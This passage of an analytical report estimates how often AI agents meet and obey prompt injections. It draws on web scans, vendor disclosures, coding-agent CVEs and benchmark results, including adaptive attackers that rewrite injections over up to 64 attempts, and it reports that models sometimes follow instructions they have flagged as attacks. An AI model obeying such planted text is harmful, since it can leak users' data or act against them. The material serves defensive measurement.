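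Both companies have a commercial interest in these cases, but outsiders can check them because the companies published the addresses. The larger problem is selection. A company that searches a very large number of pages can fill a post with alarming examples even if such pages are extremely rare. The examples are good evidence that particular techniques exist, but readers can infer little from them about how often anyone uses those techniques.

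Makers of AI assistants benefit when attacks seem rare, because people are then more likely to let an assistant read their email and spend their money. OpenAI said, without giving numbers, that it had not seen "significant adoption" by attackers. That statement fits this interest, as would a low count from a detector that misses most attacks.

Google belongs to both groups, since it makes an assistant and sells security services. Its post suits both businesses, with a reassuring finding that attacks are unsophisticated and a warning that they will grow. Its incentives give no reason to expect its figures to err in a particular direction.

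Companies also have legitimate reasons to stay silent. Publishing an injected email could expose the customer who received it, and staff may not be allowed to read private messages to confirm what a detector flagged. If a vendor published its recall for each type of attack, attackers would learn which type gets through. Even Khodayari and colleagues, who have no product to protect, kept the web addresses out of their public data. An announcement can also alert people the company is still investigating, or present half-checked results as final.

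These reasons apply mainly to the texts, the addresses and the weak points of detectors, and are much less persuasive for totals. A company that announced it had scanned 40 billion documents in a quarter and confirmed about 3,000 injections would identify no customer and teach attackers very little. Frequent, exact totals could help an attacker who sent 10,000 test emails and checked whether the count changed, but rounded quarterly figures would make that difficult.

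### Bug reports on coding agents

Companies also learn about prompt injection from outside researchers, whom they often pay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the three companies paid for reports that their coding agents could be hijacked through text the agents read, such as an issue (a bug report or request) on the software platform GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. According to the article, none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without a CVE, security scanners will not warn people who still use an affected version.

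Vendors are not always this silent. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) is a public advisory, dated 24 April, for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It covers Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and the tool that runs it on GitHub. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes a flaw in Gemini CLI and credits two outside reporters, Elad Meged and Devansh Batham.

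The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) covers a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and links to Anthropic's own advisory. GitLab's entry for the same flaw credits a reporter on HackerOne, which many companies use to run bug bounties. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) described a later set of findings and listed this CVE as part of Anthropic's response.

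The records disprove the claim that outside reports on coding agents lead to no public advisories, but not the narrower claim about the three paid reports, which remains plausible but unconfirmed. The records appear to concern different flaws from those three reports, and the two CVE entries credit people other than Guan, the researcher in The Next Web's article. They also do not show whether the companies paid for the reports behind them.

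The record may be uneven for a practical reason. An advisory lists the version that contains the fix, but no version of an LLM is completely immune to planted instructions. The Claude Code entry covers a flaw Anthropic could fix. The agent was allowed to open any page on the Hugging Face website without asking, and an attacker who got untrusted text into its context could use those requests to send out private data. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.163, but the fix did not make the model better at recognising planted instructions.

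Advisories are also a poor substitute for a count of attacks. Each one describes a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the Gemini CLI flaw in CVE-2026-12537 and recorded "none" for exploitation, even though it judged that an attacker could automate an attack and take complete control. A large number of advisories in one year may only mean that many researchers were looking for flaws.

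### What a report has to state

Vendors could supply most of the missing information in a few lines. For example, Google could have written (the figures here are invented) that it searched 2.4 billion pages in February, that 41,000 matched a phrase, and that reviewers confirmed 230 malicious pages on 52 hosts, up from 174 pages on 45 hosts among 2.3 billion in November. A reader could then see that malicious pages had risen by 32 per cent but hosts by only 16 per cent, and that the rise in hosts was small enough to be due to chance.

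For others to use its number, a report should state:

- the population searched, how the researchers chose it, and what it leaves out, such as pages behind logins;
- the dates of the data, which can be months earlier than the date of publication;
- the detection rule, including the phrases or the detector's version and threshold, and any changes during the period;
- the number of items scanned, in the same unit as the finds;
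- the number of raw matches, the number confirmed, and how reviewers decided;
- separate counts of instances, pages, hosts and templates, or of emails and distinct texts for a mail product;
- the number in each category of purpose, the definition of a hostile instruction, and whether one instruction can have several labels;
- estimates of precision and recall with the test data behind them, or a plain statement that nobody tested recall;
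- for any trend, the count and denominator in every period, with the same rule applied throughout;
- whether the total includes researchers' own tests, canary documents or cases that another company has already reported;
- anything withheld and the reason, so that readers do not mistake a missing number for zero.

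## From a count to an agent's rate of encounter

Even a complete report gives a rate for an archive or a mail stream. Whoever runs an agent needs to know how often that agent will read a hostile instruction. A product links the two:

encounters per page read = observed page rate ÷ recall × hostile share × visit weight

The observed page rate is the share of archived pages on which reviewers confirmed an instruction. Dividing by recall adds the instructions that the scan missed, and multiplying by the hostile share keeps only those that the deployer counts as attacks. The visit weight corrects for which pages the agent reads. It is 1 if the agent reads pages in the same proportions as the archive, and 2 if the pages it reads are twice as likely as archived pages to contain an instruction.

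The simplest case sets the last three factors to 1 and uses the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found. An agent that reads 50 pages a day reads 18,250 a year:

18,250 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.15 encounters a year

An agent that reads 50 pages a day would encounter a prompt injection about once every seven years. If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14 per cent. A million such agents would read 50 million pages a day and have about 400 encounters. The figure of 50 pages is an assumption, which a deployer can replace with a figure from its own logs.

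The average doesn't show how encounters are spread across agents. Suppose an agent opens the same 50 pages every morning. The chance that one of them contains an instruction is about 0.04 per cent, and if one does, the agent reads it 365 times a year. The average is still 0.15 encounters a year, but about four in 10,000 such agents encounter an instruction every day and the rest never do. Agents with routine jobs, such as checking suppliers' prices, are probably closer to this case than to the independent one.

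### Weighting by the pages an agent visits

Using a weight of 1 means assuming that the agent browses like a crawler. But Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions are rarer on the most popular sites and cluster between ranks 100,000 and one million in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. They also found low rates on banking and air travel sites, which they attributed to tighter control over what appears there.

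With a rate for each group of sites, a deployer can calculate the weight:

visit weight = sum of (share of the agent's visits × group's rate) ÷ archive's average rate

The rates below are invented to follow the Tranco pattern and average 8 per million.

| Popularity rank of domain | Share of archive | Planted pages per million | Visits by an everyday assistant | Visits by a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
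| Top 10,000 | 20% | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 20% | 5 | 12% | 20% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 30% | 17 | 6% | 50% |
| Beyond 1 million | 30% | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Average rate | | 8 | 3.3 | 10.4 |

The everyday assistant has a weight of 0.4, and the purchasing agent, which compares small suppliers, has a weight of 1.3. Popularity alone changes the encounter rate by a factor of about three in this example.

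An attacker can change an agent's rate of encounter far more than the archive's rate, because a scan counts a page once however many agents read it. Suppose someone plants an instruction on a page that appears in search results so often that it makes up one in every 10,000 pages an agent reads. The page adds less than one in a billion to the archive's rate but 100 per million to the agent's rate, about 12 times the archive average.

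Links can have a similar effect. Google found a site whose planted text tries to lure AI readers to a second page that streams endless text. The site's author apparently wanted to waste the AI's resources, but the same trick could lead an agent from a harmless page to a dangerous one. An attacker using email doesn't need a lure, because the sender chooses the recipient and an assistant that processes incoming mail reads whatever arrives. Reweighting a rate for web pages can't turn it into a rate for email.

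### What one browser agent read

The most direct evidence on encounters comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, a successor to Perplexity's earlier benchmark. They collected pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. They took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier flagged, plus up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three LLMs judged each page twice, and for 58,036 pages at least four of the six votes were that the page contained a real injection.

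The paper does not give the total number of pages the agent read, so readers can't calculate an encounter rate. The agent's rate would equal the archive's 8 per million if it had read about 7.3 billion pages (58,036 ÷ 8 per million). If it read one billion pages, its rate was 58 per million, about seven times the archive's. If it read 20 billion, its rate was about 3 per million.

The count of 58,036 is also uncertain. If the panel of LLMs wrongly passed 1 per cent of the harmless candidates, about 10,000 of the pages it kept would be false alarms. In a separate test with a different prompt, GPT-5.5, one of the three judges, wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean pages. Requiring four votes should remove many such errors, but not those the models share. The count could also be too low, because it omits every injection that neither the classifier nor the patterns caught.

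The texts differ from those in the web scans. The published benchmark contains 32,187 injections found on live sites and 6,488 kept from the earlier, synthetic benchmark. Each has one label for its main technique, and only 4,180 of the 38,675 are labelled as telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions. Even if all of those came from live sites, they would be 13 per cent of the live total, whereas 99 per cent of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to override the task. Some injections with other labels may also contain an override phrase, but a phrase list that caught only the labelled type would find about one in eight of the injections this agent read. Language explains little of the difference, because 89 per cent of the injections include English.

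Where the injections were found also matters. A quarter of the live ones came from shared documents (5,342), social media (2,030) and email (651), which Common Crawl mostly lacks. The researchers counted only injections that passed their checks and discarded any that contained other people's private information, so email may be under-represented.

### Which factor dominates

The table starts from the simplest case and varies one factor at a time.

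| Factor | Range | Encounters a day among a million agents | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed page rate | 7 to 8 per million | 350 to 400 | 1.1 |
| Recall | 100% to 10% | 400 to 4,000 | 10 |
| Hostile share | 1.2% to 100% | 5 to 400 | about 80 |
| Visit weight | 0.1 to 10 | 40 to 4,000 | 100 |

The lower page rate leaves out the two sites that supply most of the story-writing instructions. The low end of the hostile share counts only pages that ask for destruction or theft, and the high end counts all pages with a planted instruction. Neither end of the visit weight's range is based on a measurement. An agent that keeps to a few well-run sites could have a weight below 0.1, and one well-placed page could push the weight above 10.

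Most of the spread in the hostile share comes from the choice of definition, so it largely disappears once the deployer decides what to count as an attack. Visit weight and recall are real unknowns. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a range of 35 to 40,000 encounters a day, but this assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a better method is to measure each range in powers of ten and combine them as a root of summed squares:

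√(2² + 1² + 0.06²) ≈ 2.24 powers of ten, or a factor of about 170

The range is then roughly 90 to 15,500 encounters a day, with a middle value of about 1,200. For a single agent, that is between 0.03 and 5.7 encounters a year.

The visit weight accounts for four fifths of the squared spread on a log scale. Narrowing it from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would shrink the overall range from a factor of 170 to a factor of 26. Halving the spread for recall on the same scale would shrink the overall range only to a factor of about 115. A deployer should therefore study its own browsing logs before it pays for a better estimate of recall.

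These ranges do not account for the formula's assumption that the instructions a scan missed are hostile as often as those it found. Suppose a scan with a recall of 10 per cent finds 8 planted pages per million, of which 1.2 per cent are hostile. The formula gives about 1 hostile page per million. If 10 per cent of the 72 missed pages were hostile, because people with serious aims disguise their text, the true figure would be about 7. Chen and colleagues' data make this plausible. They label 16,707 injections as seeking an unauthorised action, and at least 10,219 of those must come from live sites, or 32 per cent of the live total. Their category is probably broader than destruction or theft, but the gap between 32 per cent and 1.2 per cent is large.

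### From reading to obeying

An encounter does harm only if the agent obeys, and Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test gives a first estimate of how often that happens. People checked all 5,200 runs, and the table gives the results by type of model.

| Models | Number | Runs | Obeyed | No usable output | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
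| Medium | 5 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large | 3 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size not published | 2 | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The format in which a model receives a page matters as much as the model. Across all models, 3.9 per cent of runs on plain text obeyed the injected instruction, compared with 1.1 per cent for HTML, 1.1 per cent for a structured snapshot of the page and 0.2 per cent for the raw server response. The researchers think that plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Part of the longer formats' apparent advantage comes from failed runs, since a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs produced no usable answer.

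Deployers should therefore use the rate for the format their agent receives. The 0.6 per cent rate for closed models is an average over four formats. On plain text, the small models obeyed in 8 per cent of runs and every other group in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent. If a million agents have 400 encounters a day between them, they would obey two or three instructions a day at a rate of 0.6 per cent and 32 at 8 per cent. A single agent would obey one instruction in about 1,100 years at the lower rate and one in about 85 years at the higher rate.

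These figures depend on several assumptions. The test gave each distinct wording equal weight, but agents meet common wordings more often. The request for random numbers appears on 23 per cent of all affected pages, so a model that tends to obey it would obey more often per encounter than the test suggests. Converting a page to plain text normally drops its HTTP headers, so any test instruction in a header probably never reached the model in that format. The obedience rate would then already include that loss, and a deployer who also removed header instructions from the encounter rate would count it twice.

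The measured rate also depends on what counts as obeying an injection. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on pages with injections and told them to finish every step without asking for confirmation. An LLM judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted action or an adopted tone of voice. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.7 per cent of pages. In another test from the same benchmark, which counted only cases where the attacker's goal was met, the original injections succeeded against the same model on 2.05 per cent of tasks. The two tests differ in other ways, but a loose definition can evidently raise the rate several times over.

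A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. Chen and colleagues found that, across 15 models, 74 per cent of the injections a model followed were ones it correctly flagged when asked separately to look for attacks.

### Crude instructions and skilled ones

The obedience rates above are for instructions that people left on web pages, mostly without testing them against a particular agent. Chen and colleagues tested agents against an attacker that keeps trying. For each of 1,024 tasks, their program first ran the target agent on a page with the injection as found. If the attack failed, one model analysed the agent's behaviour and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The table shows four of the seven targets.

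| Target | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Succeeded within 64 attempts, goals that change stored data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Sonnet 5 obeyed the original injections four times as often as GPT-5.5 but resisted the rewritten ones much better. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe against the originals, yet attackers who could adapt succeeded against Kimi K2 in nearly every task.

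A filter tuned to found injections has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues' detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with original injections, but when it guarded Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate within 64 attempts fell only from 93.6 to 84.2 per cent. In a blog post responding to Google's account of its tests, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had argued that a filter which catches 99 per cent of attacks is close to worthless, because attackers look for the few that still work.

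A deployer can allow for skilled attackers with a weighted average:

obeyed per encounter = (1 − s) × crude rate + s × skilled rate

Here s is the share of encountered injections that a skilled attacker has adapted to the agent. Against GPT-5.5, crude injections succeed 0.49 per cent of the time and skilled ones 65 per cent, so the two kinds would cause equal numbers of successes if s were about 0.75 per cent, or roughly one injection in 130.

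No scan has measured s, and 65 per cent is probably too high for the skilled rate. A task counted as lost if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so the text that worked might fail if the agent read it again. The attacking program also saw how the agent responded to each attempt, while a real attacker would have to practise on a copy that might not behave like the target.

This dependence on attackers' effort is why Google's 2025 post on estimating the risk from prompt injection uses only attacks that its programs have optimised. Google writes there that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. The post estimates the success rate for stealing private data but not how often an assistant would meet an email containing such an attack. Leaving that out is reasonable for a determined attacker with a chosen victim, who can make the encounter close to certain by sending the email.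 But the success rate alone is a poor basis for predicting how many incidents a company will have next year, because that number also depends on how often its assistants meet such emails.

### Combining scans, decoys and telemetry

Scans, decoys and telemetry count different things, so their sum or average is meaningless. Each can supply a different part of the calculation.

Telemetry with human-reviewed alarms replaces most of the formula. Its rate per page read already reflects which pages the agent visits, so adding a visit weight would correct for that twice. The only remaining corrections are for the detector's recall and the hostile share.

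The scan is then useful as a check. Suppose an agent's maker has confirmed 58 encounters per million pages, and a scan of the archive finds 8 per million. If the maker's detector misses little, the ratio of about 7 is the visit weight divided by the scan's recall. To separate weight from recall, the maker can run the scan's phrase list over its own confirmed injections. If a quarter of them match, the scan's recall on that traffic is about 25 per cent, the corrected archive rate is 32 per million, and the weight is 58 ÷ 32, or 1.8. This recall estimate will be too high if the maker's detector is better at catching the same well-known phrases.

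Comparisons of trends need the same care. The number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Chen and colleagues' count of distinct injections from live sites fell by 68 per cent, from 13,500 in the last quarter of 2025 to 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026. These trends may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues' count depends on how much people used the agent and on how many pages passed each check. Neither trend gives a growth rate for the formula.

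Data from decoys that wait for attackers doesn't belong in the encounter formula, because most of what reaches them is direct traffic to an exposed machine. Decoys do show which techniques exist. Canary documents can help measure how often agents obey injected instructions if the deployer controls both the pages and the agents. The deployer can put harmless instructions on its own test pages, send its agents there a known number of times, and count how often they obey. Canaries on public sites are more limited because the number of agent visits is unknown.

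A deployer should report a range when it has logged the agent's visits and has some estimate of recall for the types of injection it cares about. It should also report its definition of "hostile" and the number of pages read, so that others can substitute their own values.

An operator should report a lower bound when reviewers have confirmed encounters in its own telemetry but nobody has measured how many the detector missed. The archive's 8 per million is not a lower bound on an agent's rate of encounter, because an agent that reads mostly popular sites could have a lower rate, as the everyday assistant in the invented example does.

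A trial with no confirmed encounters gives only an upper bound on the rate. By the rule of three, no encounters in 100,000 pages means, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below 30 per million, or below 50 per million if the detector's recall is 60 per cent. That result is consistent with both the archive's rate of 8 per million and a rate of zero. Ruling out 8 per million with the 60 per cent detector would take about 625,000 pages without an encounter.

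A deployer should not give an encounter rate for email and private documents that nobody has scanned, or for attackers who choose a specific target. It can still report how often the agent obeys an injected instruction it reads, along with the kind of attack and the number of attempts.
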